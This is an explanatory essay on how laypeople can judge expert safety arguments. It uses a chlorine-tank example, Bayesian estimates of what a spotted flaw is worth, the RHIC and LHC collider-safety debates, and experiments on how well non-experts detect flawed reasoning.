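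Wrong sums are nearly as easy to spot. Suppose the engineer puts the yearly chance of a leak at 1 in 10,000 through the valve, 1 in 5,000 through the pipes and 1 in 10,000 through a collision, and gives the total as 1 in 25,000. He has added the denominators. The three chances add up to 4 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,500, which is ten times higher. Even a councillor who has forgotten how to combine chances, and knows far less about pipes than the engineer, can be very confident that there is a mistake, because a leak by any route can't be less likely than a leak through the pipes alone.

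Sometimes the conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, as when the engineer infers a very low risk from the valve's two years without a failure. The councillor can be confident that this record alone doesn't support the conclusion, but she should be less confident that nothing else does, because the engineer may have better evidence that he didn't think to mention, such as the record of other valves of the same model.

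An assessor may also know more than the expert about the subject of a premise. Suppose the engineer assumes that the night operator reads the pressure gauge every hour, because the logbook has an entry for every hour. A councillor who worked hospital night shifts for twenty years may know that tired people sometimes fill in such logs at the end of the shift. Anderson writes that laypeople's "situated knowledge" is often relevant to scientific questions. The councillor can use hers even if preemption is correct, because the engineer's training doesn't cover it. She may reasonably trust her own judgment on this point over the engineer's, but how much she should do so depends on how similar the waterworks is to the hospital, since its gauge may record readings automatically.

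Technical premises, such as the claim that the tank's steel won't become brittle in a hard frost, are the hardest for a non-expert to judge. In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, Brewer imagines that mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and that someone proposes to settle the matter by having twelve or so nonmathematicians listen to both sides. Few people would trust their verdict, and a councillor's impression of the steel deserves about as much weight. If the premise seems implausible to her, she has a reason to ask the engineer or another expert about it, but little reason to think it false.

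### When a contradiction is only apparent

The councillor may be wrong about a contradiction if she has misunderstood either statement, and experts often use ordinary words in special senses. To an engineer, a fail-safe valve is one that goes to a safe position when it fails, for instance by closing when the power is cut. So "the valve is fail-safe" and "the valve fails about once in fifty years" are consistent, although a layperson may think the second refutes the first.

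Two figures can also seem to conflict because they apply to different conditions. A steel tank might withstand 20 bar on an ordinary day but burst at 12 bar in a fire, because heat weakens steel. Experts can also seem to disagree about the facts when they are applying different standards. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) cites research on American and European soil toxicologists who set different limits for contamination, though many had trained at the same institutes. The Americans expected proof that soil was harmful before regulating it, while the Europeans expected proof that it was safe before allowing it.

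Some inconsistencies are deliberate approximations. An engineer may assume still air to estimate how concentrated escaped chlorine could become at the fence, and a steady wind towards the school to estimate how far it could drift. These assumptions contradict each other, but each overstates the danger, so if the tank is still judged safe, the contradiction doesn't undermine that conclusion.

Outsiders can easily mistake normal practice for misconduct. When hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009, many readers thought the scientists had broken the rules of science, for example by leaving out data. Watson, following the philosopher Stephen John, writes that scientists regarded the behaviour as normal and respectable.

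A lay assessor who finds a contradiction should therefore ask what the words mean and then reread every premise with the answer in mind. The engineer replied that "the works" includes the staffed control room across the road. If so, the premise that the works stands empty at night is false as written, and he should have written "the chlorine store". That mistake is harmless, but his answer raises the question of whether an operator across the road can stop the flow within a minute, which the councillors could check with a stopwatch.

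### Bohr's atom

An expert might also admit that the assumptions conflict and reply, correctly, that good science sometimes rests on inconsistent assumptions. In 1913 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus only in certain orbits, which he worked out using classical mechanics. According to classical electromagnetism, however, a circling electron gives off light continuously, loses energy and falls into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second. Bohr assumed that this doesn't happen in the permitted orbits and that the electron gives off light only when it jumps from one orbit to another.

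In Bohr's model, the electron in orbit number *n* has an energy of −13.6/*n*² electronvolts. A jump from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts, as red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. Hydrogen does give off light at that wavelength, and the model also gave the right wavelengths for hydrogen's other known spectral lines. Philosophers disagree about whether the theory was strictly inconsistent, because Bohr never applied the classical law of radiation to the permitted orbits. But he did combine ideas from theories that contradict each other, and the result was very useful.

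Physicists could accept the model's conflicting premises because they knew where to apply the classical rules and where to drop them, and could compare the results with measurements. The model's wrong answers for helium hurt nobody. The same reasons don't excuse conflicting premises in a safety argument if its conclusion depends on both of them, or if nobody can test the conclusion before relying on it.

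Suppose the engineer means the same thing by "the works" throughout. He then counts the operator as present when he calculates how long a leak would last, and as absent when he calculates who would breathe the gas. Unlike the assumptions about the wind, these both lower the estimated risk, and they can't both be true on the same night. He also can't point to a successful prediction, because the council would expect a few quiet years even from a fairly dangerous tank. He could repair the argument by calculating the risk twice, once with an operator present and once with the works empty. If the risk is very low both times, the contradiction no longer matters.

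### The case against lay criteria

Levy doubts that novices can use signs like Goldman's and Anderson's to settle a live dispute. A well-prepared debater will usually look better than an expert who debates badly. Track records can also mislead, since brake pads that work well show that your mechanic can fit them, but not that you needed new ones. Both sides of most disputes have financial interests, since many scientists depend on grants, and judging which interests distort research more takes knowledge of the field. Both sides also include people with good credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the people who manufactured doubt about climate science.

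Levy compares a novice who picks a side in such a dispute to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who settles a question in somebody else's field by assessing the evidence personally. If a physicist's verdict on vaccines is suspect, a novice's should be at least as suspect. Levy thinks people use credentials and consensus to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people they appoint, and someone who trusts the wrong institutions can apply the same criteria just as carefully and reach the wrong answer. Replying to critics in *Knowledge about skepticism*, Levy says he doubts only whether the criteria ground laypeople's knowledge in the way Goldman wanted, not whether laypeople can learn from experts.

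An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which Anderson describes, gives some support to Levy. The researchers showed people photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author described global warming as a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors described the risk as low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second agreed. Anderson thinks people can apply her criteria well but are often not disposed to, whereas Levy thinks applying them better would take expertise.

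The criteria also help little when well-qualified experts disagree. *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, 2023) describes a case from September 2021, when the UK's vaccination committee declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15, while officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. The two groups had similar credentials, and a British parent would have needed much of their expertise to assess their arguments. Giubilini and his co-authors conclude that expert authority depends partly on the public's trust, which experts can earn by being open about uncertainty and disagreement.

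Watson replies that someone can be an authority even if nobody trusts them, and that openness doesn't reliably produce trust, as the climate emails showed. But he is just as pessimistic about lay criteria, which he thinks become less reliable as the stakes rise. When specialists disagree about the facts, he advises the public to suspend judgment and warns against letting another group of non-experts settle the disagreement.

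These are strong objections to using the criteria to pick a winner in a long-running dispute between experts. They have less force against the councillor who finds a wrong sum, because she isn't choosing between experts and her reason has nothing to do with anyone's reputation. Levy also argues that disputes don't last when the signs are easy to read, so in the disputes that remain, the signs have already failed. A report that arrived at the town hall last week hasn't been through that selection, and perhaps nobody outside the company has compared premise 3 with premise 4. And Levy defines trespassing as reaching a verdict, so a councillor who only asks a question is not trespassing.

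She will also be better at some of this than her colleagues. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) criticize Goldman's approach for treating novices as uniformly competent and unbiased, when in reality they differ in how well they assess messages and their sources. An accountant on the council will be quicker to find the wrong sum, and a former night nurse to doubt the logbook.

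The hardest objection to answer is that the councillor may be unable to judge the engineer's reply to her question. In a paper on whether experts must be seen to answer objections, Levy argues that laypeople are no better at judging the replies than at judging the original claims. That is too pessimistic about some replies. If the engineer produces a staff rota with two names for every night, the councillor can ring those people. But if he replies that the second tank would hold the chlorine because of the grade of its steel, she can judge that no better than his original claim. Watson suggests that in such cases she rely on people she already trusts in neighbouring fields, who can tell her how far to trust the engineer. A fire officer who trains for chemical leaks might be suitable. If she knows nobody like that, Watson thinks she may have to suspend judgment about the steel.

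## How much does a flawed argument count against its conclusion?

Suppose the councillor asks the engineer what "the works" means, and the contradiction turns out to be real because the report relies on an operator at night, when no operator is there. The councillor now knows the argument is unsound, but she still has to decide how much less confident to be that the tank is safe.

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. A bad argument that whales live in the sea does not make it less likely that they do. Finding a flaw removes whatever support the argument seemed to give, but the flaw is evidence against the conclusion only if people defending false conclusions produce flawed arguments more often than people defending true ones. They probably do, since false conclusions are harder to support, but the difference may be small among experts who have good judgment but explain their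 reasoning poorly.

### Experts who can't explain their judgments

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests showed them. The nurses at first couldn't explain how they knew, but when researchers went through particular cases with them, they found a range of warning signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. If asked for reasons, a nurse who was right about a baby might have given no argument, or one that looked wrong to a doctor used to treating adults.

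Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied how intuition fails, and Gary Klein, who had studied experts whose intuition works, agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses and fire commanders often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters don't, because they have almost no reliable cues to learn. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunches about who was getting typhoid, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made his hunches come true.

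An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel sure because their information fits together well, even when the information is poor. An expert may also meet the conditions for one task but not another. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

The engineer has probably had hundreds of chances to learn what a worn pump sounds like, so the councillor can trust his judgment of a pump even if he can't explain it. She has less reason to trust an unexplained judgment that a major leak will almost never happen. He may never have seen one, and he can't learn much about how rare they are from years without one. A conclusion about a rare disaster therefore has to depend more on the argument for it, so a flaw in that argument matters more.

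### What a reported flaw is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a flaw should matter. Before reading any reports, the councillor expects 950 of 1,000 tanks like this one to be safe and 50 to be unsafe, so she puts the risk that hers is unsafe at 5%. Suppose that the written argument is unsound for 20% of the safe tanks and 90% of the unsafe ones. (The second figure is below 100% because most safety arguments only make their conclusions probable, so a tank can be unsafe even when the engineer reasoned well from true premises. In strict logic, a sound argument can't have a false conclusion.) These invented figures give 190 + 45 = 235 unsound arguments and 760 + 5 = 765 sound ones.

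A colleague reads the report on her tank and tells her it is flawed. He notices 60% of unsound arguments, but he also objects to 20% of sound ones, perhaps because he misunderstands technical terms. Over all 1,000 tanks, he would object to:

- 0.6 × 190 + 0.2 × 760 = 266 reports on safe tanks
- 0.6 × 45 + 0.2 × 5 = 28 reports on unsafe tanks

So 28 of the 294 tanks whose reports he objects to are unsafe, and his objection raises the probability that a tank is unsafe from 5% to about 9.5%.

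A second colleague objects to 90% of unsound arguments and only 2% of sound ones. She would object to 186.2 reports on safe tanks (0.9 × 190 + 0.02 × 760) and 40.6 on unsafe tanks (0.9 × 45 + 0.02 × 5). If she objects to a report, the probability that its tank is unsafe rises to 40.6/226.8, or about 18%.

The second colleague is better in two ways, and the table separates them.

| Unsound arguments flagged | Sound arguments flagged | Risk after an objection | Risk after no objection |
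|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 20% | 11.4% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 2% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 2% | 17.9% | 1.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. If the first colleague learned to notice 90% of flaws but kept objecting to a fifth of sound arguments, his objection would raise the estimated risk only to 11.4%. If he noticed no more flaws than before but cut his false alarms to 2%, it would raise the estimate to 17.3%. False alarms matter more because sound arguments outnumber unsound ones by more than three to one, so at his current rates his objections include 153 false alarms and only 141 real flaws. Noticing more flaws helps mainly by making it more reassuring when an assessor finds nothing wrong.

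A lay assessor should ask how often they object to arguments that turn out to be sound. This will happen rarely if they point out only contradictions and arithmetic errors, after checking what the words mean, but often if they object whenever a premise about steel sounds odd. If they object to sound and unsound arguments equally often, their objections are no evidence that an argument is unsound.

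Even a confirmed flaw is limited evidence that a tank is unsafe. Of the 235 tanks with unsound arguments, 45 (19%) are unsafe, so the councillor who has confirmed the contradiction should still think the tank is probably safe. Whether a 19% risk justifies refusing the permit is a separate question. A flaw would be much weaker evidence in a field whose experts judge safety well but often explain their reasoning badly. If 80% of the safe tanks also had unsound arguments, a confirmed flaw would raise the risk only from 5% to 5.6%. The calculation also treats all flaws alike, though a missing operator is surely a worse sign than a misprinted date.

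Someone who trusts experts may leave a reported flaw for them to address. *Trust in Expertise and Deflection of Counterevidence* (2026) uses Bayesian analysis to separate modest responses of this kind from sweeping, indefensible ones. The councillor's response is modest if she knows that her colleague often raises false alarms. It is sweeping if she would respond the same way to any flaw, whoever found it, because then no flaw could be serious enough to change her mind.

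### One in a billion becomes one in a million

The councillor should also allow for flaws that nobody has found. This matters most when the expert's estimate of the risk is extremely low, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is not, and there is no third possibility, so:

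P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one, multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. If P(X|A) stands for the chance of X given A, then P(X and A) is P(X|A)P(A). Rewriting both terms this way gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report estimates only P(X|A), the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound, and puts it at one in a billion. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound. The reader also gives a catastrophe only a one-in-a-thousand chance if the argument is unsound. The sound case then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the unsound case adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

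If someone then finds a real flaw in the argument, P(not A) becomes 1 and the estimate rises to P(X|not A), which is one in a thousand. The 19% for the tank is also a value of P(X|not A). The lower the expert's figure, the more a reader who accepts it relies on the argument.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers would need retraction if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which roughly 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Most of the statistical errors came from rounding or copying, which seldom overturns a conclusion, and physicists may be more careful than biomedical researchers.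 But a paper can also be seriously wrong without anyone retracting it.

An argument can fail in its theory, in the model built from that theory or in its calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years using an inadequate theory, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. Checking the calculations would not have revealed the errors in the model or the theory.

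Hidden flaws of this sort make little difference for ordinary risks. If the engineer had put the yearly chance of a serious leak at 10%, an extra one in a million would barely change the total, but it would make an estimate of one in a billion about a thousand times higher.

### The strangelet argument

Particle colliders are a real test of this reasoning, because physicists have had to argue that the chance of destroying the Earth is extremely small. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

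The usual answer was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this answer. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet produced would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up when it hit something. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive.

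Dar and colleagues offered a replacement argument. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, where they would make slow strangelets too. Clouds of gas would carry these into new stars, which would then explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so strangelets must be very rare. They calculated that RHIC's risk was below two in a billion per year and called this limit "fool-proof".

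Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the calculated risk, but it is the chance that the argument is wrong, not the chance of a disaster. To keep the chance of both a wrong argument and a disaster below two in a billion, the chance of a disaster if the argument is wrong would have to be less than about one in 1.5 million.

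There were separate reasons to think the probability of a disaster was very low. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for a disaster: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough, the lumps have a negative charge, and collisions between heavy nuclei can make them. They gave reasons to think each condition unlikely that didn't depend on counting exploding stars. A lay assessor could count the steps in the argument from the stars, but would need to know physics to judge these reasons.

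Other physicists found problems with the argument. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent played devil's advocate and identified premises that could fail. For example, strangelets might decay within a year. Those in space would then decay long before reaching a star, but one made at RHIC would still have time to cause damage. Kent also stated a general rule that showing a risk is below some figure requires at least that level of confidence in every premise. By this rule, a limit of two in a billion requires near-certainty about how an unknown form of matter behaves.

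Some of the mistakes can be found without knowing any physics. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their limit on the risk was two in a billion per year, which adds up to 1 over that period. As Kent pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), this limit was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a risk limit of about one in 10,000 over the collider's lifetime left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew such comments after Kent's criticism, but by then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version.

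In the revised version, Jaffe and colleagues accepted that unlikely assumptions about strangelets could defeat the limits based on the Moon and the stars. They replied that these assumptions would not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. This is a good reply, because the critics had weakened one argument for safety without adding evidence of danger. If strangelets decay too fast to reach stars, the absence of explosions is weaker evidence of safety, but the four conditions are as unlikely as before.

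Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), published five years after RHIC began running, describes a different flaw in arguments from survival. Anyone who looks back will find that their own planet has survived, however often planets are destroyed, because nobody is left to look back from a destroyed one. The flaw is less damaging to arguments about strangelets, since astronomers could still notice if other planets or stars had been destroyed. It matters most for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and so arrive without warning.

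Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the argument by reasoning that if disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which they took to show that natural disasters of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. They put the yearly risk from colliders below one in a trillion. Kent replied, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that the repair contained "a fundamental error". A strangelet that drifted past before the solar system formed would not have stopped the Earth from forming, so the Earth's late formation can't be used to infer how common strangelets are. The repair may still work for vacuum decay, which would presumably make a region permanently uninhabitable.

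### Changing arguments about black holes

The other fear was that a collider would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues calculated in the Brookhaven review that gravity in a RHIC collision would be far too weak to make one. According to Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole.

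Two teams undermined this assurance in 2001. One of them, Giddings and Thomas, calculated in *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories* that if space has extra dimensions of a certain kind, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the laboratory CERN was building near Geneva, could make many black holes. In 2003, a CERN safety group concluded that such black holes would be harmless because they would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. In 2004, Unruh and Schützhold showed in *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect* that the standard derivation of this radiation depends on what happens at energies where known physics probably breaks down. They concluded that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question".

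CERN then commissioned more work. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, did not rely on evaporation alone. Their argument has three layers:

1. Black holes made at the LHC should decay almost instantly. Hawking radiation is one reason, but there is also a more general one: in quantum mechanics, an object made from ordinary particles can normally turn back into ordinary particles.
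2. If they don't decay, most would have an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them. Both are still here, so charged black holes must be harmless.
3. If they neither decay nor keep their charge, their effect depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter during the Sun's lifetime. Above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous distance is left.

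The first two layers complement each other unusually well. A black hole would lose its charge by a process that relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong, the first layer may fail, but the black holes would probably keep their charge, which the second layer requires.

A layered argument fails only if every layer does, whereas a chain of 30 steps fails if any step does. If each of three layers has the same 0.3% chance of failure as the strangelet argument, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.003<sup>3</sup>, or about one in 37 million. But the second and third layers both assume that cosmic rays would have made the same black holes, so their failures may not be independent. If the third failed half the time when the second did, the chance that all three fail would be 0.003 × 0.003 × 0.5, or about one in 220,000, which is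 still far below 0.3%.

The people checking the argument were not fully independent either. CERN's official safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, relies heavily on the work of Giddings and Mangano, and Mangano was one of the review's five authors. A new collider also needs a new analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016).

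Johnson, a legal scholar, writes that the repeated changes of argument could be a sign that the research was aimed at a particular result. He quotes John Ellis of CERN, who said in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". If physicists would have produced a safety argument whether or not the collider was safe, the fact that they produced one is not evidence of safety. Readers would have to judge the argument on its merits, which few people can do.

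But Ellis also said he was confident because new worries always came back to the argument from cosmic rays. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic ray collisions with the Earth have already amounted to about 100,000 LHC programmes. CERN also kept the argument from Hawking radiation, although Johnson suggests it was dropped. The 2008 review still says that black holes should evaporate, and it adds arguments in case they don't. A change of argument is a worse sign when the new argument replaces a failed one than when it is added to one that still stands. In the black hole case, the early changes were replacements and the later ones were additions.

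The nurses were right about the danger before they could explain why, but by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the physicists' intuition about whether the collider was safe deserves little trust. Although the physicists had long experience of judging which speculations in physics come to nothing, no one has had practice at telling safe colliders from planet-destroying ones. A lay assessor in 2004 had good reason to ask for a better argument, and much less reason to believe that the LHC was dangerous.

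### Would this forbid everything?

A small chance that a safety argument is flawed is not always a reason to avoid acting. If it were, it would seem that nobody should do anything, because any argument might contain a hidden flaw, even the argument that it is safe to drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. People have also dropped billions of pencils, so the belief that it is safe hardly depends on an argument, and P(X|not A) in the formula is tiny. Where P(X|not A) is larger, a second independent argument can reduce the chance that every argument fails.

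A flawed report could have overstated the risk as well as understated it, and if its estimate is moderate, the error could be large in either direction. But if it puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be far higher and can't be lower by more than one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the estimate in their example would be 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million. This is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

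In *Unknown unknowns*, a column in *Physics World*, the philosopher Robert Crease (2016) criticises a writer who wanted the LHC stopped because it might cause a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. Crease calls this a fallacy that turns a lack of evidence into a reason to act. He distinguishes established probabilities, such as those for coin tosses, which rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, from "fictive" ones, which people work out from assumptions they can't test. He thinks it would be folly to act on fictive probabilities.

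Crease is right about P(X|not A). We have no data on how often colliders destroy planets when their safety arguments are flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give this probability. But people can estimate P(not A) by counting how often published arguments turn out to be wrong. The distinction also counts against very low official figures, such as the limit of two in a billion for RHIC. That limit is fictive in Crease's sense too, because it came from assumptions about strangelets, which nobody has ever seen.

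His objection works best against people who can't describe any way for the disaster to happen. Ord and colleagues would dismiss those people's worries too, as they dismiss the one about the pencil. The concern about black holes was more specific, since physicists had published calculations showing how the LHC might make them. The councillor's concern is more specific still, because she can point to a particular flaw, the hours when nobody is there to stop a leak.

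## How well do non-experts detect bad reasoning in tests?

The rates at which the councillor's two colleagues noticed flaws and raised false alarms were invented for the example. To measure real rates, researchers can give people material already known to be sound or flawed and count how often they object to the flawed items (the hit rate) and to the sound ones (the false-alarm rate). Many experiments collect ratings instead of objections, but a few provide enough detail to calculate both rates. The material comes from social science, courtrooms and politics, so the results apply only indirectly to a chlorine tank.

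### Guessing which findings will hold up

A finding replicates if other researchers repeat the study with new data and get the same result. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) tested whether people can predict this from how plausible a finding seems. They showed 233 people without a PhD in psychology short descriptions of 27 studies, 14 of which had replicated. People who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, and those who were also told the strength of the original evidence were right 67% of the time. Someone who predicted that every study would replicate would have been right 52% of the time.

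The participants did much better on the studies they agreed about. According to *Preprint*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by the same three researchers, most participants expected ten of the studies to replicate, and nine did. Most expected four to fail, and all four failed. Opinion was split on the other 13, of which five replicated. The one study that most participants wrongly expected to replicate had found that people felt worse after comparing themselves with somebody whom everyone liked and respected, which sounds like common sense.

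These people had some help from experts, who had rewritten the studies in plain language. More than half of the participants were first-year psychology students. All of them were judging claims about how people behave, which everyone has a lifetime of experience with, whereas a councillor has no such experience with steel.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, paid 405 online workers to read the original abstracts and methods of 89 psychology studies, rather than plain-language versions. Of these studies, 36 had replicated. The workers read carefully enough to give the right number of participants in 92% of their answers. But their average forecast of the chance of replication was above 50% for all 89 studies, so as a group they would not have objected to any of the 53 that failed to replicate.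 The studies they rated most likely to replicate did not replicate more often than the rest. They gave lower forecasts to findings that surprised them, but those findings were not significantly more likely to fail.

Plain language may not explain the whole difference, because Wang's workers also had the harder test. Researchers who forecast the results of the same psychology studies were right only 58% of the time, compared with 86% and 67% in the two projects that supplied Hoogeveen's studies.

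Training in research methods may not help much either. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) compared 88 undergraduates with 98 more experienced people, mostly graduate students and researchers. Before any discussion, the undergraduates' forecasts of whether a claim would replicate were on the right side of 50% about 68% of the time, and the experienced group's about 64%. Both groups did about as well as someone answering "yes" every time, who would have scored 66% because 19 of the 29 claims replicated. The experienced participants knew about statistics and study design, but they weren't specialists in the topics, such as Italian humour during lockdown.

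### Explanations that explain nothing

Non-experts should be able to spot some flaws, such as an explanation that only repeats what it is meant to explain. If the engineer wrote that the valve rarely fails because it is reliable, a councillor could notice that he had given no reason.

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested how well non-experts detect bad explanations in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. One of the 18 items concerned the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the result. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which adds nothing to either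 explanation.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that all three of Weisberg's groups (81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts) preferred the good explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts.

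Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, compared with 0.88 and −0.28 in the original experiment. So people can tell an explanation from a restatement, but many are fairly satisfied with a restatement. Even some senior neuroscientists in the online study rated a restatement 2 or 3. The irrelevant neuroscience again raised the ratings given by people with less expertise.

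The neuroscience effect is less reliable than its fame suggests. Väth's team also gave the curse-of-knowledge item to 887 biology and biochemistry students over more than a decade. The brain scans lowered the students' rating of the good explanation and hardly changed their rating of the bad one. But a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants found a mild effect among laypeople. Irrelevant technical detail may therefore earn a safety report slightly more credit than it deserves, but it probably won't keep most readers from noticing the report's flaws.

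Thinking harder might not help people detect bad reasoning when it is credited to an expert. Littrell, Meyers and Fugelsang (2022) asked people to explain why statements were or were not true. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, giving explanations made people less receptive to fake news and to vague statements that sounded profound, but not to empty scientific statements credited to experts.

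### Jurors and judges

A reader can know every relevant fact about a study and still not see what is wrong with it. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) gave 223 people eligible for jury service in California a summary of an invented child abuse trial. A psychologist testifying for the defence described his study of 200 children, who had a medical check-up and then answered questions about it. In the sound version of the study, half the children got misleading questions and half got neutral ones, so he could compare their answers.

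The other versions each had one flaw. In one, all the children got misleading questions, so there was no control group to compare them with. In another, the misleading questions were about minor details and the neutral ones about the main events, so the psychologist couldn't tell whether the wording or the topic had caused the children's mistakes (a confound). In the last, the interviewer knew the expected result and might have influenced the children.

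| Version of the study | Average quality rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Sound | 4.85 |
| No control group | 3.77 |
| Confound | 4.28 |
| Interviewer knew the expected result | 4.32 |

Only the drop for the missing control group was statistically significant. The jurors may have sensed something wrong with the other two versions, but those differences were small enough to be chance. Most jurors noticed the relevant facts in these versions but didn't treat them as serious faults. Of those who read the version with the confound, 86% correctly reported that only the children who got misleading questions were asked about minor details. In the last version, 90% knew that the interviewer had been told what to expect. A councillor could make the same mistake by reading that the works is empty at night without realising that the operator who is supposed to stop a leak won't be there.

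In 2009, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez also found that jurors marked down a study only when it had no control group. The case involved sexual harassment, and the study was about how advertisements affect men's behaviour. In another experiment that McAuliff and Duckworth describe, only jurors who enjoy demanding thinking noticed that the control group was missing.

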